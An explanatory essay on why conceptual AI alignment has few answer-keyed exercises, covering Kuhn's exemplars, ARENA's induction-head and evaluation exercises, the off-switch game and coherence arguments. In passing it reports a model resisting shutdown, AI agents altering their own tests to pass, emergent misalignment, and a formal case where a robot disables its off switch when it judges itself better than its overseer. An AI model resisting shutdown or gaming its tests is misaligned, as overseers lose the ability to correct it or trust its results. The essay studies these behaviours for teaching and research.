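# Why theoretical and conceptual AI alignment has few textbook exercises

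## What is a textbook exercise, and why might a research field need them?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Some parts of the work are far easier for newcomers to practise than others. Someone learning interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained model, can give a small language model a random string of words repeated twice and look for the components that let it predict the second copy from the first. Other researchers have already found such components and described how they behave, so the learner can check the result. Someone who wants to work on what the word "agent" should mean can write a definition, notice that it makes a thermostat an agent, and change it, but they have no established answer to tell them whether the change was an improvement.

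The two learners are entering different branches of the subject. Empirical alignment research gets its main results from experiments on trained models. It includes evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and interpretability. In theoretical alignment research, a researcher defines an idealised system and proves mathematically how it would behave. Conceptual alignment research works mainly by argument, and tries to clarify what the problem is, which concepts describe it and whether a proposed solution could work. These branches overlap in areas such as agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and change themselves. Agent foundations is both theoretical and conceptual because researchers have to choose their definitions before they can prove anything about them.

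The Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, has a page of exercises, which it describes as problems with solutions, or at least with a clear feedback loop. The feedback comes from an answer key, which can be any agreed way to tell whether an answer is right, such as a worked solution, a proof check, an automatic test or a known measurement. Interpretability has plenty of answer keys, many of them in ARENA, a programming course for people entering alignment. An open problem in agent foundations has no answer key, even when it is carefully stated.

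### Learning from solved problems

The best-known argument that exercises do more than give students fluency in applying a chapter's theory comes from Thomas Kuhn. If fluency were all they gave, as is ordinarily assumed, a field with few exercises would only train its newcomers a little more slowly. Kuhn makes the argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), chiefly in a 1969 postscript, and in the later essay *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*. Kuhn, who had studied physics before turning to its history, starts from a common complaint among physics students, who say that they read a chapter, understood it perfectly, and then could not do the problems. Almost always, they are stuck on setting up the equation. Once they have the right equation, only manipulation remains.

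Kuhn's example is Newton's second law, f = ma, or force equals mass times acceleration. A student can recite and rearrange it after one lecture, but mechanics problems do not use the law in that form. For a body in free fall it becomes

mg = m d²s/dt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, s is the distance fallen and d²s/dt² is the body's acceleration. To write this down, the student has to see that the body's weight, mg, is the only force that counts. For a simple pendulum, a small mass on a string of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, the law becomes

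mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt²

Here only the part of the weight that pulls along the arc matters. The acceleration is the change in the rate of swing multiplied by the length of the string, and the minus sign records that gravity pulls the mass back towards the middle. Two masses that move on connected springs need a pair of equations, of which the first is

m₁ d²s₁/dt² + k₁s₁ = k₂(s₂ − s₁ + d)

with s₁ and s₂ for the positions of the masses, k₁ and k₂ for the stiffness of the springs and d for a fixed distance. The second mass's position appears in the first mass's equation, so the student has to solve the two together. For a gyroscope the family likeness to f = ma is harder still to find.

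Students can't work out from the symbols f = ma alone how to get from the falling body to the springs, which is why Kuhn calls the law a "law-sketch." On his account, they learn to see an unfamiliar arrangement as like one they have already solved by working through many such cases. Kuhn calls these solved cases exemplars. Students meet them in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of chapters, and every physicist starts with roughly the same ones, such as the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets.

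Kuhn doubts that a teacher could skip the examples and instead give students rules for matching equations to situations. Science textbooks contain very few such rules. When a philosopher asks scientists for them, the scientists tend to struggle to answer, or to give rules that differ from their colleagues' and may be flawed. A philosopher could construct a set of rules that fits all past practice, but several different sets would fit it equally well, and they could give different results on the next problem.

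Researchers also solve new problems by seeing how they resemble solved ones. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see the pendulum in the same way. Christiaan Huygens then found the centre of oscillation of a solid swinging body by treating the body as a collection of Galileo's point pendulums, joined together and released in mid-swing. Daniel Bernoulli treated water running out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum. He imagined that each particle, once out, rises separately as high as its speed will take it, and from this he could work out the speed of the jet. All three used the principle that actual descent equals potential ascent, but Kuhn argues that those words would mean almost nothing to a reader who had never seen the problems.

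Kuhn illustrates the learning itself with a simpler example, a child at the zoo. Johnny's father points out a swan. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. After a few more corrections, Johnny can sort swans, geese and ducks as well as his father can, though he may be unable to define any of them. When describing a computer model of this process, Kuhn notes that it works only if the birds really fall into clusters and somebody already knows which bird belongs in which cluster. Physics meets both conditions for pendulums. Someone learning to tell good definitions of agency from bad ones may have no teacher who already knows which are which, and cannot be certain that the definitions fall into clusters.

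In Kuhn's view, end-of-chapter problems exist mainly to teach students how to fit a known law to new cases, and inventing a new theory cannot be taught in the same way. Much of agent foundations looks more like invention, because the field still lacks a general law that students could adapt to each new case.

### Fields before their first exemplars

Exemplars belong to what Kuhn calls normal science, research that builds on past achievements a community accepts as its foundation. Such an achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Most of what they then do is solve puzzles, by which Kuhn means problems that have an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. A jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes can't test anyone's skill, because it might be impossible to solve. A lasting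 peace and a cure for cancer are often not puzzles either, however important they are, because they may have no solution. The rules are also part of what defines a puzzle. For decades astronomers failed to derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed altering the law of gravity at short distances, which would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. In 1750 one of them found how to apply the law as it stood.

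A field that does not yet have its first shared achievement is usually called preparadigmatic. Its members do not yet share exemplars, methods or standards for a good result. Kuhn's main case is the study of light before Newton. One school took light to be particles that bodies give off, another a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third an interaction between the medium and something the eye sends out. Each school treated the phenomena its own theory explained best as central. With no common belief to rely on, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote in response to rival schools as much as about nature. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists who made real discoveries, but their results did not accumulate in the way that those of later optics did. The study of electricity was in a similar state until Benjamin Franklin and his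 immediate successors produced a theory that covered nearly all the known effects about equally well.

Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic", and they disagree about whether agent foundations could ever have a paradigm. In the cases Kuhn describes, the scientific achievement came first and the textbooks with their problems came later, in many sciences not until the nineteenth century. A shortage of exercises may therefore be more a symptom of a field's immaturity than a cause of it. A new problem set becomes an exemplar only when other people start to model their own work on it.

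### Three jobs that an exercise does

Kuhn's account runs together several things that are worth separating, because a field can have one without the others.

Exercises teach techniques, such as solving a differential equation. They also teach the skill Kuhn cares about most, which is seeing how a new problem is like ones the student has already solved.

Textbook exercises let students show their competence to other people. A student who solves a recognised problem has evidence of their ability, both for themselves and for a supervisor or employer who has never met them. Exercises can serve this purpose only because they are known to have solutions, which makes a student's failure informative too. When a newcomer spends six months on an open question in agent foundations without result, nobody learns much about their ability, because the question may not be soluble.

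Exercises also transmit a shared idea of what a good problem is. Students seldom hear this idea stated, but absorb it from the problems their teachers set and the answers that earn marks. Kuhn writes that a scientist who learns a paradigm acquires theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture", which is why a change of paradigm also changes people's view of which problems are legitimate. This is the hardest of the three jobs to do by other means, and the one that worries Kuhn's critics.

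### The doubt about indoctrination

If exercises pass on standards without argument, they may train people not to question a framework that deserves questioning. Karl Popper, who held that science advances by bold conjecture and severe criticism, raised this objection in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He accepted that Kuhn's normal scientist exists but thought we should feel sorry for such a person, who "has been taught in a dogmatic spirit" and has learned a technique without asking for the reason behind it. He recalled that in about 1933 a friend had complained of engineering students who wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience and who were uneasy with unsettled theories. Popper also denied that a science needs one ruling framework at a time, since rival theories of matter had competed since antiquity, with constant and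 fruitful discussion between them.

Kuhn concedes much of this. He calls scientific training narrow and rigid, probably more so than any other except perhaps orthodox theology, and admits that it is not well designed to produce people who find fresh approaches. He contrasts it with the education of philosophers and historians, who read original works and must judge competing solutions for themselves. But he argues that rigidity in individuals does little harm to the community, because somebody young or new to the field usually brings the new idea, and the rest can follow within a generation. He thinks the rigidity even helps, because people with exact expectations notice when something has gone wrong. In his reply to Popper in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, Kuhn added that revolutions need normal science, including revolutions that come about through criticism.

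A more recent defence, Samuel Schindler's *Normal Science*, argues that Kuhn never thought working scientists were dogmatic. They stay with a paradigm because it has succeeded where its rivals failed, which is a good reason to stay. Schindler argues that the passages that sound like dogma are about students, who Kuhn says accept theories "on the authority of teacher and text, not because of evidence". This answers the charge of dogmatism against researchers but not against exercises, which are part of students' training. Schindler replies that students mature and can then judge the paradigm for themselves.

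That reply is persuasive for physics, where the framework was well established before anyone drilled students in it, and where measurements eventually expose wrong predictions. It applies only partly to agent foundations. Exercises built on an unproven definition of agency could make students fluent in the definition and attached to it, with few measurements to reveal its failure. Kuhn's defence also allows a generation for the correction, which is a long time in AI. These problems don't rule out exercises, but they do make it important what students practise.

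### Background, derivation and judgement

Exercises for alignment theory come in three kinds, and people who disagree about whether the field has enough exercises are often thinking of different kinds.

A *background exercise* is a problem in ordinary mathematics or programming that prepares a student for alignment research. Examples include calculating the expected value of a gamble and writing the code that trains a small neural network. Such an exercise need not mention alignment, and its answer key comes from mathematics or programming.

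A *derivation exercise* asks for a proof or calculation within a given alignment formalism, which is a set of mathematical definitions meant to represent a real question. For example, to study whether an AI system would let its operators switch it off, a formalism might model the system as choosing the action with the highest expected score while being unsure what its operators want. The exercise would then ask the student to prove under what conditions such a system lets its operators switch it off. People can agree on whether the proof is correct even if they disagree about whether the formalism represents the question well.

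In a *judgement exercise*, the student decides whether a formalism, argument or proposal fits the real question, or looks for a better one. In the same case, the student might consider whether a score-maximiser that is uncertain about what humans want resembles any system people are likely to build, or whether the formalism leaves out what the system might do before anyone reaches for the switch. Two competent researchers can agree on every line of the proof and still disagree about these questions.

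In Kuhn's pendulum problem, the student has to judge which forces matter in order to set up the equation, and then solve it. A physics examiner can mark that judgement as confidently as the algebra because physicists agreed long ago on which equation suits a pendulum. Alignment theory already has mathematical exercises, some with full solutions. If it lacks something that physics has, the most likely candidate is prior agreement about which mathematical model suits a problem. Without that agreement, nobody can write an answer key for an exercise that tests judgement.

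## What makes an exercise in interpretability or evaluations repeatable?

Courses in empirical alignment research mostly avoid the lack of an answer key by having students reproduce published results. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) has built a whole course this way.

### How the course works

ARENA described a programme of four or five weeks in its call for applicants to its ninth run, in October and November 2026. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. The second week covers interpretability and transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The third covers reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding some of its actions. The Iliad Intensive, a course in alignment theory, borrows a day of this material. The fourth week covers evaluations. Students spend the last week replicating the results of a paper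 they choose and extending them if they can.

Most days start at ten with a lecture. After that, students work in pairs through a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code they can run and change. The notebook describes a function and leaves its body blank. The students write the body and run a ready-made test, which passes or fails. Students who get stuck can read hints and then a worked solution, or text a teaching assistant. The notebooks often contain more than a day's work, so students skip parts or look at the answers.

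ARENA took its emphasis on exercises, and much of its introductory material, from MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp that Redwood Research ran for people entering alignment. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, has written many of the later exercises. McDougall starts from a paper or existing code, reproduces the main results, and writes an explanation of anything that was hard to follow. McDougall then splits the working code into functions that each depend on one idea, and these become the exercises. Mistakes made during the replication often become hints.

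Early in 2026 McDougall added a chapter on what ARENA calls alignment science, along with new interpretability material. *New ARENA material* (2026), the post announcing the additions, lists the research behind each set of exercises. Each set takes a day or two. In one, students replicate a paper that found a simple geometric pattern in how language models represent true and false statements. Another covers emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In a third, students find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant persona from more fanciful ones, then shift the activity along that direction.

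### Finding an induction head

The exercise with the repeated string of random words is worth following in detail because each step involves a number. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, does this with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. At each position, the head divides its attention among the current token and the ones before it, in shares that add up to one.

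Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote TransformerLens, the software library ARENA's students use to look inside language models. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows how to search for induction heads in GPT-2 Small. The student generates 50 random tokens, adds a copy to the end, and gives the model all 100. Ten such sequences are enough for a stable average.

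The student first measures how well the model predicts each token. The usual measure is the loss,

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its guesses evenly over all of them would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. GPT-2 can do even worse than this on the first copy, because it expects English and gives most of its probability to tokens that would make sense. On the second copy the next token is no longer a surprise to anything that can detect the repetition. A model that gave the right token a probability of 90% would have a loss of only 0.1. When the student plots the average loss by position, it falls steeply at the halfway point.

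The student then looks for the heads responsible. Suppose "violin" comes just before "seven" in the random string. When the model reaches the second "violin", the first one is 50 places back, and "seven", the token it should predict next, is 49 places back. A head that helps the model continue the pattern should therefore attend 49 places back throughout the second copy. The student calculates the average share of attention that each of the 144 heads gives to that position. A head that spread its attention evenly would score between 1% and 2%. Head 5 in layer 5 (counting from zero) scores much higher. With a shorter string of 20 tokens, the student can also plot that head's attention and see a diagonal stripe 19 places back.

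This score shows where a head attends, which doesn't prove that the model relies on that head. To test that, the student can remove the head by setting part of its calculation to zero, then measure the loss again. TransformerLens demonstrates the method on a different head and an ordinary English sentence, where removing head 8 in layer 0 raises the loss from 4.00 to 5.45. (The accompanying text mistakenly gives the head's number as 7, but the code shows 8.) To finish the induction exercise, the student changes the layer, head and input, and checks whether the loss on the second copy rises. It should, though perhaps not by much, because GPT-2 has more than one induction head and the others can still perform the same function. Removing a low-scoring head as well gives the student a baseline for comparison.

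*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how the mechanism works in small models. It needs two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position a record of the token just before it. At the second "violin", the later head can then search for a position whose record is "violin", which is the position of "seven", and raise the probability of "seven". In pencil-and-paper exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, students instead construct the mechanism by writing out the matrices that would make a pair of heads copy text. Anyone who can multiply matrices can check the answer.

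### Why other people can repeat it

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so a student in 2026 studies the same model Nanda did. The random tokens change on every run, but the same head should score highest.

The induction heads that students look for also have a measurable definition, which took researchers some work to reach. Olsson and colleagues admit that their earlier paper had used the term vaguely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. For the 2022 paper they chose a narrower definition, based on what a head does when the input is a repeated random sequence. They used random tokens to rule out heads that only seem to continue a pattern because they attend to words that would plausibly come next. Real heads fall along a continuum, but a clear group of them scores far above chance. This meets Kuhn's two conditions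 for learning to sort birds, because the heads form a cluster and somebody already knows which heads belong to it.

Students can check their answers without an expert. They can find errors in their code by running the test attached to each function, and errors in their reasoning by comparing their results with the published one. For instance, a student who counts 50 places back will measure attention to the earlier copy of the same token, and their grid of scores won't match the published result. They can then find the mistake without asking anyone whether their idea of an induction head is a good one.

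All this takes very little computing power. GPT-2 Small has around 80 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the saved output in Nanda's notebook shows that the code ran on an ordinary processor. Nanda designed the library to minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. Learning the material takes longer than running the code. One self-taught student, who described the exercise in a post called *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, needed about eight hours and spent most of them on ARENA's material.

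The steps also come in a sensible order. Path patching, a method for tracing how one part of a model affects another, has many variants, some of them complicated. McDougall's exercises start with the simplest, which follows a component's effect directly to the model's output. A student who fails at a later step knows that the earlier ones worked, so there are fewer places to look for the error.

Someone who has finished the exercise is close to doing research. They can repeat the search on DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with half as many layers, by changing the model's name in the code. Penzai, another toolkit for examining neural networks, includes a notebook that applies the same test to one of Google's Gemma models. Small changes to the question can lead to new findings. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that some induction heads do more than the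 standard description allows. At a repeated token, these heads also use what came before it to attend to the earlier continuation that best predicts what comes next. Saanum was studying how heads use earlier copies of a token, which the beginner's exercise also measures.

### Building an evaluation

An evaluation exercise has some of the same advantages. In ARENA's evaluations week, students build their own multiple-choice benchmark, a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a pair of students wants to measure how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. They first work out what harm this could do and which behaviour would reveal it. They write a few questions by hand, have a language model write many more in the same style, and throw out the bad ones. Then they run the questions on several models with Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute, and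 compare the scores.

Anyone with the same questions, model and settings can repeat the last step. Ready-made evaluations make this especially easy. For example, a student can install Inspect Evals' *ARC*, a set of grade-school science questions, with one command and run it on a model of their choice. People wrote those questions for human tests, so the correct answers already exist.

The students' own benchmark has no such key. Inspect can count how often a model picks the option they marked as flattering, but that count doesn't show whether the questions measure flattery or something else, such as ignorance of the facts. According to ARENA's report on its eighth run, participants often found that the evaluations exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track than earlier weeks had. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a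 weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance.

Part of that guidance is ordinary statistics. On questions with four options, a model that guesses will get about 25% right, so a score of 30% means little. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and another model that scores 83 may be no better. A course can set and mark calculations like these, but a student's choice of questions is much harder to mark. The participants also called the evaluations exercises less polished, so their complaints may partly reflect rough teaching material. Even so, they could not learn from a better notebook whether a new benchmark measures the right thing.

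McDougall's 2026 exercises avoid this problem by having students reproduce published results. In one set, students first replicate an investigation of how models respond to users who show signs of psychosis. They then build a small version of Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model questions another over a long conversation, and use it to reproduce some published results on whether models blow the whistle on wrongdoing. Students can again check their work against known results, though this may not stay possible for as long as it has with GPT-2, because evaluations often use models that companies host on their own servers, and companies withdraw old models. *New ARENA material* lists unsupported models and outdated software among the problems that its tested notebooks spare students.

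### What the 2026 participants reported

ARENA surveyed its first two cohorts of 2026 at the start and end of the course. The scores are averages out of 10.

| | ARENA 7.0, January–February | ARENA 8.0, May–June |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Overall enjoyment | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Enjoyment of the exercises | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Confidence in interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
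| Confidence in reinforcement learning, before and after | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Confidence in evaluations, before and after | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Named interpretability as their favourite part | 15 | 9 |
| Named evaluations as their favourite part | 4 | 1 |

The participants clearly liked the course and left it feeling more capable. But they rated their own confidence, and ARENA had no comparison group of similar applicants who studied alone or did something else. Both cohorts finished more confident in evaluations than in the other two subjects, even though the 8.0 cohort complained about the feedback in the evaluations week, so confidence may be a poor guide to how well students had checked their work. Applicants already have to pass a coding test, and ARENA would learn more about participants' skills by giving them a comparable test at the end than it can from the survey.

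The surveys also can't separate the effect of the exercises from that of the rest of the programme. Participants in both cohorts guessed that they would have needed more than nine weeks to learn the material alone. But the notebooks are free online, and one participant in the eighth run told ARENA that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Others praised the teaching assistants, the pair programming and the lunches with researchers. Good exercises make all of this easier to organise, since two strangers can sit down together and know what they are trying to do, but they don't account for the whole benefit.

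The career results are modest so far. At the end of the seventh run, four of the 29 participants were in hiring processes for technical AI safety jobs, and ARENA credits the course with one of these. Nearly all the others were applying for such jobs or planning to. Of the 26 people who finished the eighth run, six had confirmed full-time jobs in the field, but they had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through the course. Eight more were applying, five planned to apply later and one had chosen a neighbouring field. These counts were taken on the final day, so they leave out any jobs found later, and they are weak evidence of whether the training changed what people chose to work on.

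### Measuring something and knowing what it means

A student who finds the head in layer 5 has confirmed a measurement. Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts. They studied 34 models during training and removed heads more than 50,000 times. For small models made only of attention layers, they considered the evidence strong and causal. For large models, it was mostly correlational. Induction heads formed at the same stage of training at which in-context learning improved, but some third change could have produced both. Repeating the 50-token exercise would not show whether induction heads caused the improvement.

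Researchers are also still revising the account of what the heads do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Wallace, Bau and colleagues at Northeastern University distinguish two kinds of induction. One copies text token by token, as in the original description. The other copies meaning, much as a person who knows the word "windowpane" can write it down without copying each letter. Random tokens make the exercise easy to check, and a test that uses them can find the first kind of induction, but it is badly suited to finding the second because a random string has no larger meaning to copy.

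ARENA tries to teach some of this caution. McDougall used to advise students to write the code without an AI assistant, but now suggests that more of them use one to move faster and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. McDougall thinks the course is still worth using, partly because AI agents write decent first drafts but may later alter their own tests to pass them. So the notebooks include exercises about experiments that go wrong. In the set on emergent misalignment, students have to explain why an attempt to steer a model by changing its internal activity failed. Another set revisits an experiment by Palisade Research in which a model took steps to avoid being shut down before it had finished its tasks. Students vary the set-up to find out whether the model was resisting its operators or had misunderstood what they wanted.

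These exercises come close to judgement exercises, since the student has to decide what a result means. But students can usually test their interpretation with another experiment, which they can't do when they doubt a definition of agency. If they think a model resisted shutdown because its instructions were unclear, they can clarify the instructions and run it again. If it still resists, unclear instructions were not the whole explanation.

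## Which parts of theoretical work can be marked right or wrong?

Much theoretical work has an answer key too. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a machine that might let a person turn it off, shows how much such a key can cover. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model to examine an informal argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper quotes a version from Stuart Russell, one of its four authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

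### A problem with an answer key

A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it would help or harm a certain person. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, and the person knows how good or bad the action would be for them.

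Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −15 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's other two options are worth

acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15) = 5

waiting, if the person never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better by 3, which is the expected harm that the person prevents (0.2 × 15).

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so waiting is worth

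0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−15) × e = 8 − 11e

Waiting is worth more than 5, the value of acting, only if e is below 3/11, or about 0.27. Above that, the robot does better to act without asking. If e is 0.5, the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 2.5, half as much as acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning. It would stop good and bad actions equally often, so the robot could learn nothing from it.

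An examiner could also ask when the robot should wait if it is more confident that the action is good. If it is 95% sure, acting is worth 8.75 and waiting 9.5 − 10.25e, where e is the person's error rate, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 7%. If the robot is certain, it should act rather than wait if there is any chance that the person will err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is certain what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

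A harder part of the exercise might separate the two kinds of error. If the person stops every harmful action but also 40% of the good ones, waiting is worth 4.8, so the robot prefers to act, which is worth 5. If the person never stops a good action, waiting is worth slightly more than 5 even when they catch only a few of the harmful ones. With these numbers, too much caution threatens the person's authority more than too little.

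The paper's general results are also open to checking. One covers a robot whose beliefs about the action's worth follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option, π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's worth. E is an average over the robot's beliefs, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's decisions depend more closely on the action's worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the interruptions were random.

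The proof sketch contains a mistake, although its final formula is correct. One step requires the smaller of two terms, one for the comparison with acting and one for the comparison with switching off. When the robot expects the action to do good, the term for acting is smaller, but the sketch uses the term for switching off. Anyone who redoes the algebra can find the mistake.

### What the calculation leaves open

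It is much harder to mark an answer to the question "Does this show that uncertain machines will accept shutdown?" Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion, that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs. How far either claim holds for real machines depends on several assumptions:

- The robot wants what is best for the person and treats the person's decision as evidence about it. A machine that was unsure about some unrelated goal would have no reason to ask.
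- The person knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by having Nature choose the value, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. An operator faced with a plan from a very capable system may be closer to the toddler.
- The robot's probabilities are about right. If it believes the action is 99% likely to be good when the true figure is 80%, it will overrule anyone who errs more than about 1.5% of the time.
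- The robot can learn about the person's interests only from the person's decision.
- The robot faces a single decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work, and over a longer period a robot might lose the uncertainty that made it wait.

The paper calls the fourth assumption an important limitation. Suppose the robot can disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide, with probability d of getting the decision wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, this is worth 8 − 11d, so the robot prefers it to waiting whenever d is smaller than e, that is, whenever the robot is a better judge than the person.

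An examiner can mark that calculation too. But it doesn't show whether future systems will judge people's interests better than people do, or whether designers could build a system that would leave the switch alone even if it did. Designers can't simply make the robot less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants is more willing to wait but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

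### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, drew a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems that fits this case well. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he called a problem well structured to the extent that a machine could apply a definite test for a solution and the solver can set out the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves in advance. Ill-structured problems lack some of these features. His main example is an architect designing a house. The client can't list every requirement at the start, and some occur to people only once they see a design. The architect makes progress by breaking off smaller problems that are structured enough to solve.

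Simon saw no sharp boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems. Problems usually start out ill structured and become well structured when somebody prepares them for solving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prepared the off-switch game by deciding that the robot would have three options, that its goal would be the person's welfare, and that the person would know the action's worth. A student who is given the payoffs and asked for the largest acceptable e starts after those decisions, and can do the calculation without noticing that the robot might find another source of information.

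An ill-structured problem can still have better and worse answers. A house that leaks or has no stairs, for example, is badly designed. Answering the off-switch question by pointing to the robot's other sources of information is more useful than saying that the model is too simple, though neither reply could be checked against an answer key.

### From money pumps to utility functions

Researchers have argued for much longer about the coherence argument, which is meant to show that very capable agents will behave as though they were maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The argument usually starts with a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This person starts with A, trades it for C, then trades C for B. Because they prefer A to B, they then pay a small amount to swap B for A, which leaves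 them with A again but less money.

Students can practise constructing trades like these, and a teacher can check each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used such examples to argue for utility functions in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In a later discussion he said that to understand utility as he does, people would need "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One set, he suggested, might ask students to work out how to pump money from an agent whose choices allegedly break the rules of expected utility, and to do this a few dozen times.

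In the best-known theorem here, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries are consistent with maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that an agent who prefers X to Y still prefers the mixture containing X when both are mixed with the same chance of a third lottery. Continuity requires that, if the agent ranks Y between X and Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

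The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that this theorem doesn't mention losing money. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, set out the usual argument in three steps. First, theorems are supposed to show that an agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and isn't better in any way. Second, sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. Third, these agents will therefore look like maximisers of expected utility. People often add that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had defended a related but weaker claim, that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals.

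Thornley objects to the first step. Leonard Savage's theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's, except that it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Neither theorem is about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. A student can check all of this by reading the theorems.

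### The quarrel over completeness

The harder part of the dispute is whether capable agents will have complete preferences. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences.

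This case has a money pump too. The agent starts with the egg and is offered the album, which it may accept because it has no preference between them. It is then offered the egg minus a dollar in exchange for the album. It may accept again, which would leave it a dollar worse off than if it had kept the egg. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg keeps the album. Thornley proves that an agent following the policy never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

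Yudkowsky, unconvinced, offered in a comment on the post to complete the theorem himself. Whenever the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped the money pump, and he expected no objection from an agent with no preference. Thornley again answered with the policy, under which the agent refuses the last trade.

Another commenter did find a fault in the policy as first stated. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed $10 for a gamble with much better prospects, but wins only $1. If somebody then offers $9 for its winnings, the policy forbids the trade because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down, even though the agent now has only $1. Thornley agreed that this was a fault and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

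Thornley also made a partial concession about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. It might pick C over A, pay a penny to move from C to B, and pay another to move from B to A. If it knows these offers are coming, it will take A at the start and lose nothing. Thornley later became less sure that advanced AI systems would know their future offers, and accepted that there might be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

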